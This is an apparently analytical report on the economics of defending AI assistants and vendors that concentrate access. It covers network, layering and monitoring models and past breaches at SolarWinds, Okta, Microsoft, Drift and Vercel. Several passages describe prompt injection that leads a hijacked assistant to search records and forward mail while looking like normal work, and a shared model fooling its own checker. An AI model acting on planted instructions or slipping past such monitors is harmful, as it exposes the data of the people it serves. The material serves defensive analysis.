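In many circumstances, the Designer does best to build a star, a network in which every outer node connects only to a central one, and to put all the defence at the centre. Suppose a star has 20 nodes, the Designer has 20 units of defence and the Adversary has 10 units of attack. If the Designer gives each node one unit, an Adversary who attacks the centre with all 10 units wins it 91% of the time and can then reach every other node. If the Designer puts all 20 units at the centre, the Adversary's chance of winning it falls to 33%. The outer nodes are then easy to take, but each connects to the others only through the centre.

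An office assistant is already the centre of a star network that includes the mailbox, customer records and shared drive. A vendor's token store is the centre of a much larger one. The result supports spending on these centres if the money actually protects them. It can protect a token store, because encryption and access controls are ordinary engineering. The assistant is harder to defend because its language model can follow planted instructions, so the money may do more good if spent on the ordinary software that decides which tool calls to allow.

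Goyal and Vigier also identify conditions under which several hubs or separate networks work better. To see what splitting can change in the simple contest, suppose the company replaces its assistant with two unconnected ones, each with ten nodes and ten units of defence, and the Adversary sends five units against each.

| | One star | Two separate stars |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing everything | 33% | 11% |
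| Chance of losing something through a centre | 33% | 56% |
| Average share of the systems lost | 33% | 33% |

Splitting access between two assistants is worthwhile if losing everything would do far more than twice the damage of losing half. This may be true of a customer list and a manager's outgoing mail, which a criminal can combine to commit invoice fraud. However, neither assistant can then do a task that needs both sources.

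Few companies have the Designer's freedom. The sales manager's employer can rearrange its own connections, but it can't spend its defence budget on the vendor's token store. In *How to Defend a Network*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2015) ask which nodes are worth defending to keep a network working. Their answer relies partly on separators, sets of nodes whose removal splits the network. A node can therefore deserve protection because it connects other parts of the network, even if it holds nothing valuable.

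### Adding layers

A company can also layer its defences so that an attacker has to get past several in a row. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) examines how well this works against huge numbers of attempts. A worm or botnet repeats one technique, so a defence that stops it once usually stops it every time. AI could make each attempt different, so each would have a new chance of getting through.

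Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past one defence, n the number of defences and N the number of attempts. If all of them are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets past every defence is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Here L is a probability, not a sum of money. A single attempt gets past all n defences with probability p^n and fails with probability 1 − p^n, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N.

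Suppose there are three defences and each lets through 10% of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A fourth such defence cuts this chance to 9.5%. When the probabilities are small, the number of attempts an attacker needs, N, is roughly L/p^n, where L is the chance of at least one success, p is the chance that each defence fails and n is the number of defences. Every added defence therefore multiplies N by 1/p. Even weak defences can keep the risk low if there are enough of them. Lohn calculates that ten defences that each fail 43% of the time hold the risk from five attempts to 0.1%, and that another 17 would hold the risk from five million attempts to the same level.

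Defences that only slow the attacker down can also be useful. In Lohn's delay model, every defence eventually fails, but the defender has time to notice the attack. If both sides become faster by the same factor, a single attack is no more likely to succeed, though each attacker can make more attacks. A small change in the relative speed of attacker and defender matters much more. Defenders can improve this ratio by slowing down risky actions, for example by requiring a person's approval or limiting transfers. A limit on how many customer records an assistant can fetch per hour would slow a thief down.

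Lohn then considers attackers who learn. Once such an attacker breaks a defence, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender discovers the attack and repairs everything. An attacker needs n(1 − p)/p failed attempts on average to get past all n defences. If each attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, the chance that at least one of N_A attackers gets through unnoticed is

1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^N_A

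In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The formula gives a breach risk of about 4%. Doubling the number of attackers roughly doubles that risk, but doubling any one of the other three numbers cuts it to about 1 in 100 million.

This calculation assumes that every attacker gets the average number of attempts, but with 100,000 attackers, some will be much luckier than average. If each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting past one defence unnoticed. The chance of getting past all 15 is about 1 in 22,000, so four or five of the 100,000 attackers would succeed, and a company with exactly 15 defences would almost certainly suffer a breach. The company would need about 22 defences to bring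 that risk below 5%. Lohn's main point still holds, since seven more defences are enough to deal with the lucky attackers.

### When layers fail together

The formulas also assume that getting past one defence doesn't help with the next, which can be false when an attacker has a powerful credential. Suppose five defences protect the office assistant. A filter screens incoming mail, the language model ignores suspicious commands, a rule limits which tools it can call, the manager approves outgoing messages, and the mail service monitors for unusual activity. A thief with the assistant's mail token goes straight to the mail service and faces only that monitoring.

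Let c be the chance that an attempt yields such a credential, and suppose the credential bypasses every defence. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then

c + (1 − c) × p^n

With five independent defences that each let through 10% of attempts, 1,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of at least one success. If c is 0.1%, that chance rises to 64%. Adding five more defences would barely change it, because the chance of success on each attempt can't fall below c. The company would do better to make the credential harder to steal, shorten its life or narrow its scope. A defence is also more valuable if it still works after the theft, such as a limit that the mail service itself enforces.

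Using the same AI model in several places creates a similar problem. If a company uses one copy of a model as its assistant and another to check the assistant's actions, an instruction that fools the first may also fool the second. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a fault in a model shared by many agents can affect all of them at once, so adding agents doesn't spread the risk. Like a vendor's token store, a shared model can also become a better target as more agents depend on it.

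### Watching more entrances

Layers stand one behind another, whereas connections stand side by side, and each new one gives attackers another place to try. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies what this does to a defender with limited attention. An attacker and a defender each choose how much to invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens attacks and also weakens the defender's tools, because attackers learn to evade whatever the defender has installed. For a single attack surface, meaning one place to attack, the probability of a breach is

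q = q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the probability before either side invests in AI, h is the added strength of the attacker's AI, and d is the defender's investment. The effectiveness of that investment depends on δ, which falls as the attacker adapts, and on s, the amount of warning information the defender can process.

In Bono's model, an attacker has more to gain from learning to evade a defence when the defender has invested more in it, so some spending on defence leads to spending on attack. The best level of investment in defence is higher than in Gordon and Loeb's model, which is the special case of Bono's where the attacker doesn't respond.

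A security team's attention thins out as connections multiply. Analysts who can investigate 100 alerts a day can give 50 to each of two connections, but only 10 to each of ten. The logs themselves don't thin out, since adding a connection deletes nothing from the others, but someone still has to make sense of them. Bono captures the effect in a ratio:

R₀ = αN^ρ ÷ (δ₀s × [1 + γ(N − 1)])

The ratio compares how much the first unit of attacking AI raises the breach risk with how much the first unit of defensive AI lowers it. A value above 1 favours the attacker. N is the number of surfaces, and α and δ₀ measure the initial strength of each side's AI. If ρ is 1, each surface gets an equal share of a fixed amount of attention, and if ρ is 0, each gets the full amount. γ measures how much a warning on one surface helps detect attacks on another, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help).

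The table shows how many times larger the ratio becomes than it would be with a single connection, when ρ is 1.

| Sharing of warnings (γ) | 2 connections | 10 connections | 50 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full sharing cancels the effect of extra connections on the ratio, and modest sharing limits it. With γ at 0.1, the ratio can grow at most tenfold, however many connections the company adds. For the office assistant, sharing means reading the logs together. An email from a stranger, a search through customer records and a message to a new address may each look harmless, but all three within a minute look like theft.

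The total risk still rises with the number of connections, since each adds its own chance of a breach. Bono also treats γ as given and doesn't model the cost of producing it. If a company can monitor a new connection with software at little cost, ρ is closer to 0 and the problem is smaller from the start.

Shared warnings work best against attacks that touch several surfaces, so they encourage attackers to use simpler attacks that touch fewer. Bono expects attackers with a lot at stake, such as governments, to switch and keep attacking. An attacker who gives up the customer database, for example, may still steal a lot through the mailbox alone.

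Bono also points out that shared warnings can't prevent a supply-chain compromise. An attacker who controls a supplier automatically gains access to its customers, and warnings can only help to detect what the attacker does next. For example, if a thief steals the tokens a vendor stores for its customers, those customers may compare logs and notice the same unusual queries, but only after the thief has their tokens.

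Companies would have to cooperate to compare logs, and each would bear its own costs while all shared the benefit. Bono argues that companies therefore spend too little on shared detection and too much on private defences, some of which only divert attackers to other companies. Bono extends the model to this conclusion through economic reasoning, without a formal derivation.

### Finding weaknesses or repairing breaches

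A company can spend its security budget on finding weaknesses before attackers do, or on preparing to shut attackers out quickly after they find one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies how to divide money between the two. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other responds. Here the defender first buys a rate of discovery, m, and a rate of repair, μ. The attacker sees both and chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching for a weakness.

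Each unit of effort costs the attacker c_A and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds weaknesses. The two sides race, and the attacker wins with probability

ra ÷ (ra + m)

A successful attacker keeps access for an average time of 1/μ and earns v for each unit of time. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all if

m × μ ≥ vr ÷ c_A

The right-hand side is a version of the attacker's profit condition, since it rises with the reward and falls with the cost of searching. The left-hand side is a product, so doubling either discovery or repair brings the defender equally close to deterrence. The cheapest way to deter the attacker therefore depends on the prices of discovery and repair.

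Suppose the product of the discovery and repair rates has to reach 4, both rates start at 1, and each extra unit of discovery costs 0.6 and each extra unit of repair 1.2, in arbitrary units. Reaching the target would cost 1.8 by raising discovery alone and 3.6 by raising repair alone. The cheapest mix costs 1.59 and raises discovery to 2.83 and repair to 1.41. The discovery rate ends up twice the repair rate because each unit of discovery costs half as much.

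Deterring attacks isn't always worth the cost. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks are so cheap that the product would have to reach 32 to deter them. The defender does best to leave discovery at its starting level and spend only on repair. Compared with a defender who can invest only in discovery, this cuts the expected time under the attacker's control from 0.79 to 0.30 and total costs, including losses, from 6.57 to 4.10. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on attacks. But language models are making attacks cheaper, and in this example, where attacks are cheap, quick repair is a better investment than deterrence.

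Faster repair can shorten compromises without making them rarer. Suppose deterrence requires the product of discovery and repair to be 16. A defender who can buy only discovery raises discovery to 2.78 and leaves repair at 1, while one who can buy both chooses 1.21 for discovery and 2.30 for repair. The product is 2.78 either way, so the attacker still succeeds 58% of the time, but the expected time under the attacker's control falls from 0.58 to 0.25. Faster repair would have discouraged some attacks, but the defender responds by spending less on discovery, which cancels that effect.

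This holds only while the defender pays for both and attacks continue. If discovery stays the same, faster repair also makes compromises rarer, because the attacker has less to gain. In another of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, extra spending on repair alone reduces the probability of compromise from 50% to 36%. A company that improves its incident response and keeps its testing budget should therefore have fewer and shorter breaches.

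The value of a repair also depends on how many attacks it stops. Suppose testers find one of 1,000 possible attacks at random in each round, and each repair blocks only the attack they found. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to block all of them, because they keep finding the same ones again. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, they need about 29 rounds. Removing a permission that many planted instructions rely on is a much broader repair than blocking one wording of an instruction. New tools keep adding attacks, so some may always remain unblocked, even if testers eventually deal with each known one.

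Majumdar and Chavan assume that the attacker earns money steadily for as long as access lasts. That assumption fits a criminal who uses a hijacked assistant to send fraudulent invoices for weeks. But a thief who copies the customer records in ten minutes has most of the value before anyone responds, and repairing the system the next day won't get the records back. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when harm can't be reversed and review can't catch the action before it happens, only prevention helps.

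### Where the models agree and conflict

In all these models, the next dollar should go where it prevents the most loss, which isn't always where the weakness is greatest. Several also favour spending on defences that work against many attacks. A well-protected token store covers every customer, a credential with narrower permissions limits the damage from every theft that uses it, and a broad repair stops a whole family of attacks.

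Goyal and Vigier often favour putting all the defence in one place, whereas Lohn favours adding more layers of defence. A company can do both if every attack has to pass through the centre, but the advice conflicts when an attacker can go around it. Layers around the assistant don't stop someone who has stolen its token, so the company also has to spend part of its budget on defences at the vendor and at the services that accept the token.

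Gordon and Loeb's model allows a firm to leave its most vulnerable information unprotected if protecting it costs too much. That is reasonable for a shared drive that holds nothing important and gives no access to other systems. But if outsiders can edit the drive's files and an AI assistant reads them, an attacker could use the drive to reach everything else the assistant can access. The firm should then disconnect the drive, even though its contents alone would not justify the effort.

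The models also differ on how a company should respond to other firms' security spending. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a company should invest if its partners do, while in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues it has less reason to. If attackers choose the most profitable victim, as Bono assumes, protection that diverts them to other victims is worth buying for one company but may be wasteful for companies as a whole.

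Prevention and repair draw on the same budget, and the best split can differ for two connections of the same agent. Repair does little once a trade secret has leaked, so a company should spend on keeping the agent away from the secret or on blocking the ways the agent could send it out. With outgoing invoices, a bank may still be able to reverse a payment, so an alarm that reaches the finance department within an hour could save most of the money.

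## Historical cases: single sign-on and supply-chain breaches before agents

Companies concentrated access in a few places long before they had AI agents. With single sign-on, one login opens many services because each service trusts an identity provider, such as Facebook or Microsoft, to confirm who the user is. A software supplier is in a similar position when thousands of customers install its updates without inspecting them. Official reviews and the companies' own reports describe five breaches of identity providers and software suppliers between 2018 and 2023 in enough detail to compare the customers an attacker could reach with those the attacker then exploited.

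Five famous cases show how much work some attackers will put into breaching a hub. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, researchers link the group that stole Microsoft's signing key to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. They also link it to the 2011 theft of the secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes, which tens of millions of people used. The five cases can't show how often attackers prefer hubs to other targets, because nobody publishes reviews of hubs that attackers left alone.

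### How the attackers got in

In 2018, attackers stole Facebook access tokens, which keep people logged in without retyping their passwords. Three bugs had combined to expose the tokens through "View As", a feature that shows users how their profile looks to someone else. *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018), the company's account of the attack, describes an automated technique that moved from each account to its friends and then to their friends, collecting about 400,000 tokens. The attackers then used some of these people's friend lists to steal tokens for about 30 million people. They copied names and contact details from 15 million of them, fuller profiles from another 14 million, and nothing from the remaining million. Rosen gave no motive, and the FBI had asked Facebook not to discuss who was responsible.

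SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers got into the system that assembles Orion's updates and added a hidden back door to updates that SolarWinds signed and distributed from March 2020. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers had been inside the company for at least nine months before they tested the method in October 2019, so they prepared for more than a year. SolarWinds couldn't establish how they first got in, but it considered an unknown software flaw, password guessing and phishing the most likely routes.

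The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded an infected update. The company estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) put the number hacked at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* describes the attack's main purpose as espionage.

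The 2022 attack on GitHub, where companies store their software code, involved the same kind of token that AI agents use. Customers of Heroku, which runs applications, and Travis CI, which tests them, had given those services OAuth tokens for their GitHub accounts. A thief obtained these tokens. GitHub doubted that they came from its own systems, because it doesn't store them in usable form. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), for most affected users the thief first listed the organizations they belonged to, then chose which to target, and copied private code from dozens of them.

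One of them was npm, a GitHub-owned registry where programmers download JavaScript packages. The thief found a key to npm's cloud storage in its private code and used it to take the usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords of about 100,000 people from a 2015 archive, along with two organizations' private packages. According to GitHub's *npm security update* (2022), the thief didn't alter any published packages. Altered packages could have exposed everyone who installed them to attack.

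Okta sells single sign-on to more than 18,000 companies. In September 2023, an attacker entered its customer support system with the password of a service account, which is an account meant for software. An Okta employee had saved the password to a personal Google account, and the attacker probably found it there or on the employee's own device. Customers had uploaded recordings of their browser traffic to the support system to help Okta diagnose faults, and some of these recordings contained session tokens. Bradbury (2023) reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the attacker opened files from 134 customers and used the tokens to take over login sessions at five. The three targets Okta named, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, all sell security or network services to other companies, so the attacker may have been looking for more companies that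 connect to many others.

The Microsoft breach gave the attackers the widest access of the five. A group called Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board ties to the Chinese government, stole a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. With the key, the group could forge tokens. Because Microsoft's mail system didn't properly check which kind of key had signed a token, the forgeries also worked on business and government accounts. The group could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

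In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to break into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft without finding out how the group got the key.

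| Breach | Within the attacker's reach | Exploited further | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 30 million people whose tokens the attackers stole | 29 million | 97% |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | up to 18,000 customers who downloaded the update | about 100 | about 0.6% |
| Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | users of both services with a GitHub connection (GitHub gave no total) | dozens of organizations | unknown |
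| Okta, 2023 | 134 customers whose files the attacker opened | 5 | 3.7% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | essentially every Exchange Online account | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | close to zero |

### Why attackers left most victims alone

Part of the gap at SolarWinds exists because the 18,000 includes customers who never installed the update and others who ran it on servers without internet access, where the back door couldn't contact the attackers. The attackers therefore exploited more than 0.6% of the customers they could reach, but SolarWinds didn't publish the size of either group, so outsiders can't tell how much more. Okta's figure has a similar problem because only some of the files contained session tokens. The five victims may have been a large share of the customers whose sessions the attacker could take over.

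Even so, the SolarWinds attackers held back. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, describes how they could choose among victims. The back door looked up a web address that contained the name of the victim's internal network in coded form. The attackers could then send a reply that either opened a channel to the victim or permanently disabled the back door. This let them sort thousands of victims with very little effort.

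Exploiting a victim took far more work. FireEye, quoted by Janes, said the attacks took "meticulous planning and manual interaction". The attackers often set up separate servers for a single victim. They named servers after machines on the victim's own network and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. At a pace of about 100 victims in nine months, they would have needed 135 years to exploit all 18,000.

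But a shortage of labour can't fully explain the gap. Attackers who only lacked time would have kept every back door open for later. A shutdown switch is useful to attackers who fear discovery, and this group also removed its back doors once it could log in with ordinary credentials.

Each additional victim makes discovery more likely, and at a hub one discovery can end the attacker's access to every victim. If each victim has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 63% with 100 victims and over 99% with 500. In practice, three of the five Okta customers reported suspicious activity themselves, and 1Password reported it just a day after the intrusion began. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 limited its attack because it weighed the information it wanted against the risk of detection.

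Many of the other customers also had little that these attackers wanted. The State Department mailboxes that Storm-0558 opened included those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. The group probably had no interest in companies uninvolved in such matters, even if it could easily have read their mail. The GitHub thief listed private repositories only for accounts that looked interesting.

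The Facebook attackers took almost everything they could reach with the stolen tokens. Every profile has roughly the same layout, so one script could copy millions of them without anyone having to judge which were worth reading. The scale of the copying also exposed the attack. Facebook noticed an unusual spike in activity on September 14, identified it as an attack on September 25 and fixed the vulnerability within two days.

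Yet even these attackers didn't use all their access. Someone who controls a Facebook account can often log in to other services with it. *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) found that about 42,000 of the million most popular websites accepted Facebook logins. Rosen reported that the attack didn't extend to third-party apps. Entering them would have taken a different procedure for each service, and what an attacker could steal would also have varied.

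### Would automation close the gap?

The attackers often carried out steps in bulk when the same method worked on every victim, and became selective when a step required judgement. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Okta's intruder stole the names and email addresses of nearly all of Okta's support users but took over sessions at only five customers. The GitHub thief listed organizations in bulk and then chose a few of them.

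Language models make judgement cheaper. Searching the State Department's 60,000 emails for passwords would cost about $7 to $12 at the rate Carlini and colleagues paid in 2025, if the emails are about as long as Enron's. A model can also search private code for a cloud key, or log in to many different websites and work out what each one holds. Automation should therefore close much of the gap that labour explains.

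It does less to narrow the gap that stealth explains, at least for spies, who want access to last and so still have reason to leave most customers alone. A criminal who can profit from the data quickly has less to lose from discovery. Suppose a thief can empty 1,000 accounts one after another, and each has a 1% chance of raising the alarm. If the vendor cancels every token at the first alarm, the thief gets about 100 accounts on average. If the vendor takes a day to react and the thief's software needs only an hour, the thief gets all 1,000.

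Vendors have often been slower than that. Okta disabled the compromised account 18 days after 1Password's first report. It had suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, and for two weeks it missed the file downloads in its own logs because it checked only the entries created when someone opened a file through a support case. The attacker had opened files from the Files tab, which created a different entry. Okta found the downloads after BeyondTrust supplied an IP address that the attacker had used.

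The low shares of customers exploited in the SolarWinds and Microsoft attacks are a poor guide to what a criminal would do with the same access. Both attacks were espionage, and most companies' data interests criminals more than foreign governments. A forecast for AI vendors that assumes attackers would exploit only 0.6% of customers could be far too low.

### What a single login does for defenders

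Without single sign-on, users usually need a password for each service, and people reuse passwords. Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested 95 popular websites and apps that accept Facebook logins, and only two required users who signed up through Facebook to set a password as well. If a user sets no password on the other 93, a thief who learns the one she reuses elsewhere can get into them only through Facebook. A single provider can also add a second login step for all the services at once, so that each doesn't have to add its own.

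A break-in at the identity provider can expose every service behind it, and this larger loss can outweigh these advantages. Suppose a company uses 20 services, each with its own passwords and a 2% chance per year of a break-in, so its expected loss is 0.4 services a year. If it puts all 20 behind one identity provider with a 1% chance of a break-in, the expected loss falls to 0.2 services, though the company now risks losing all 20 together. If the provider attracts enough attackers to raise its risk to 3%, the expected loss is 0.6 services, and separate passwords would be safer.

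That calculation assumes that a provider's failure harms everyone who depends on it. But Storm-0558 left nearly all of Microsoft's customers alone, so an ordinary company's risk was much smaller than the chance of a breach at Microsoft. Part of the case for centralization therefore depends on attackers remaining selective, which becomes less likely as exploiting each victim gets cheaper.

Central logs are another advantage. Exchange Online could record each time someone opened a mailbox item, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA concluded that Storm-0558 couldn't have avoided leaving such records. But customers only got this log with a premium licence. The State Department had bought the licence and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which uncovered the intrusion in June 2023. The Commerce Department hadn't bought it, and Microsoft couldn't supply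 the missing records afterwards. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge.

In four of the five cases, someone other than the hub's owner noticed the attack first. The State Department warned Microsoft, 1Password warned Okta, and FireEye discovered the SolarWinds campaign after finding intruders in its own network. GitHub spotted the misuse of Heroku's and Travis CI's tokens. Only Facebook detected its own attack. A company that connects to a hub shouldn't assume that the hub's owner will notice a theft, and has good reason to want logs it can read itself.

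A central provider can also cut off an attacker everywhere at once. *Facebook Login update* (Rosen, 2018) reports that Facebook reset the tokens of 90 million accounts, 40 million of them as a precaution. When Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to phishing the people whose mail it had been reading, but now had to attack them separately.

Such a cutoff can also disrupt customers. The Stack's *GitHub hacked, npm data downloaded in an evolving supply chain attack* reports that Heroku switched off its GitHub connection to contain the theft, which stopped its customers from publishing applications from GitHub through Heroku's dashboard. Microsoft's outage in 2021 had the same effect on a larger scale, and Microsoft kept a five-year-old key in service for two more years because it feared another one. Because a mistake at a hub disrupts everyone who relies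 on it, its operators are tempted to put off changes that would make it safer. Goyal and Vigier's advice to concentrate defence at the centre helps customers only if the centre's owner follows it, and the Board found that Microsoft lacked protections that other large cloud providers had.

### Cutting off a hijacker

Locking an attacker out of the identity provider doesn't necessarily lock them out of the services behind it. When someone logs in through Facebook, the service checks the person's identity with Facebook once, then stores its own cookie in the browser and relies on that cookie for later visits. Changing the password of a hijacked Facebook account blocks new logins by the attacker, but the attacker's existing cookies may still work at every service.

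Ghasemisharif and colleagues created their own accounts on 29 websites and in 66 iPhone apps, logged in to them with a hijacked Facebook cookie, and then tried everything a victim could do to remove the intruder.

- 85 of the 95 services (89.5%) gave the user no way to end active sessions.
- At 71 of them (74.7%), nothing the user did removed the hijacker.
- Only nine threatened the hijacker's access when the user reset her Facebook password. Seven of these logged everyone out, and two asked for a new Facebook login at each session.
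- On 22 of the 29 websites, the hijacker could take lasting control by changing the account's email address or password.

None of the 95 services actively told the user that another device was logged in. In the Uber app, the researchers could follow the victim's trips live, and they once tipped the driver from the attacker's phone. A hijacker could also open accounts in the victim's name at services she hadn't joined yet and wait for her to start using them. She would miss these even if she checked every account she had opened herself.

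The researchers presented their results in August 2018, a month before Facebook discovered its breach. Rosen wrote that the token reset forced people to log back in to Facebook or any apps that used its login. Judging by these tests, the reset would not have removed an attacker from most of those apps once they were inside. Facebook's users avoided this problem because the attackers hadn't entered any of the apps.

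As a remedy, Ghasemisharif and colleagues designed "single sign-off". The identity provider would keep a list of every service a user had entered with its login. When the user reported a hijacking, it would send each service a signed message to end all her sessions and cancel its tokens. A service that was itself an identity provider would pass the message on, because one hijacked account could give an attacker access to a chain of others. Of the identity providers they examined, 52% also accepted logins from other providers. The researchers hadn't built the system, and it would work only at services that adopted it. Their tests used only Facebook logins and are eight years old, so services may have improved since.

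An AI agent's connections are easier to cut off, because an OAuth token stops working as soon as the mail service cancels it. But cancelling the token doesn't protect anything the thief has already found. At npm, the thief used a GitHub token to get a cloud key, and revoking the token didn't disable the key. After a theft from an agent vendor, a customer therefore also has to replace any passwords and keys in the mail and files the agent could read.

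### How far the comparison with agents goes

An AI vendor that stores tokens is in almost the same position as Heroku and Travis CI were, so the breach of those two companies is the closest precedent for the theft of Drift's tokens in 2025. Okta's breach shows that support files and logs are also a risk for such vendors. These can hold copies of tokens with much weaker protection than the token store.

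SolarWinds is a closer match for the supplier of a popular MCP server. A customer's network settings can limit the damage in both cases. The Orion back door was useless on a server that couldn't reach the internet, and a malicious MCP server that can't send data out would be similarly limited. But an agent often needs outside services to do its job, so isolating it may be harder than isolating a program that monitors a company's own network.

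The comparison does not hold for prompt injection. An identity provider handles names, passwords and tokens according to fixed rules. A cleverly worded email to the Secretary of Commerce could not have made Microsoft's mail system release her mail, so Storm-0558 had to steal a key. An outsider can try that approach with an AI assistant, and each attempt takes only the effort of writing a message instead of months of work. But each success opens only one company's accounts, not those of all the vendor's customers.

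Injection also undermines some of the defences that worked in the earlier breaches. The State Department's alerts flagged unfamiliar applications opening mailboxes and familiar ones behaving unusually. A hijacked assistant reads mail through its usual application, so only the second kind of alert could catch it, and a single search followed by one forwarded message may look like normal work. Once Microsoft had invalidated the stolen key, it could treat every later use of that key as hostile. After an injection there may be no stolen credential to cancel, because the agent used its own valid token. The owner has to find and remove the planted text or revoke the permission the attacker used.

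## Incident reports: breaches and demonstrated attacks on AI tools since 2025

Since the summer of 2025, criminals have repeatedly stolen from AI tools and the companies that host them, and security researchers have published many demonstrations of other attacks. A demonstration proves that an attack can work on a particular product, while a real attack also shows that somebody thought it was worth the effort, and sometimes what they gained. Most of the real attacks did not require tricking a language model.

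### Drift: one vendor's tokens, hundreds of customers

Drift is a sales chatbot from the software company Salesloft. It chats with visitors to a company's website and sends the information it collects to that company's customer database, often a Salesforce account. To do this, Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts. Salesloft later reported that an intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. The theft closely resembled the one at Heroku and Travis CI three years earlier.

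*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what Google's threat researchers saw the thieves do with the tokens, starting on August 8. The thieves first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each database, a quick way to judge how much there was to steal. Then they exported the records in bulk and searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Support cases can contain these credentials because customers paste them in when asking for help. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

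Google said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. That figure counts the organizations the thieves could reach, and they may have stolen data from fewer. Their access to email was much narrower. On August 9 they used Drift's mail tokens to read messages in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google accounts. They could open only the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift.

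Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20, two days after the last theft that Google had observed. This ended the thieves' access, but they had already taken the data. Okta reported that someone had tried to get into its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. The token was valid, but the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

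Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, and did not report a sum of money. The thieves wanted the customer records for further break-ins, so the value of the theft depended on which credentials victims had left in their support cases and how quickly they replaced them. The thieves deleted their query jobs to hide the theft, but the logs survived, and victims could use them to find out what had been taken.

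### Vercel: five steps from an AI tool to customers' secrets

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had read some of its customers' environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it starts. Developers commonly keep database passwords and keys for other services in them. Vercel (2026) traced the break-in through these steps:

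1. The attacker compromised Context.ai, a small AI tool that connected to its users' Google accounts.
2. One user was a Vercel employee, and the attacker took over that employee's Google work account.
3. The Google account opened the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there the attacker moved into one of Vercel's internal environments.
5. In that environment, the attacker listed customers' variables and decrypted those that Vercel's systems could read.

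Context.ai said the employee had signed up with a work account and granted every requested permission. Vercel hadn't bought the tool for its staff, so it had little reason to list Context.ai among its suppliers. The compromise may have affected hundreds of Context.ai users at many organizations. An attacker who searches a few hundred such accounts needs only one whose owner can access a bigger hub.

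Vercel first said the attack affected a limited subset of customers, then found a small number of additional compromised accounts, and never published a total. While searching its logs, it also found a few customers with signs of compromise that were unrelated to this attack and apparently hadn't started at Vercel. Vercel and several partners checked the code packages it publishes, which many other companies install, and found no tampering. It told customers to replace any exposed keys and warned that deleting a project wouldn't help, because a stolen database password still works after the project is deleted. Vercel closed the incident in October.

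A seller on a criminal forum asked $2 million for what they described as Vercel's data. That figure is a poor measure of the prize in the break-even formula because the seller chose it, nobody has shown that anyone paid it, and the seller may have exaggerated what was on offer. It is reasonable to treat it as the most the seller hoped to get.

### Unreadable variables as a natural comparison

The intruder took ordinary variables, which Vercel can decrypt and display again. Customers can also mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody can read it back through Vercel's interface. Vercel reported in April that it had no evidence of access to the sensitive variables.

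This comes close to an experiment, because the same attacker was in the same systems at the same time, and the two groups of secrets differed in how Vercel stored them. Customers chose which secrets to mark as sensitive, so the groups weren't random, but that probably strengthens the result. People tend to mark their most valuable secrets as sensitive, and a thief should have wanted those more.

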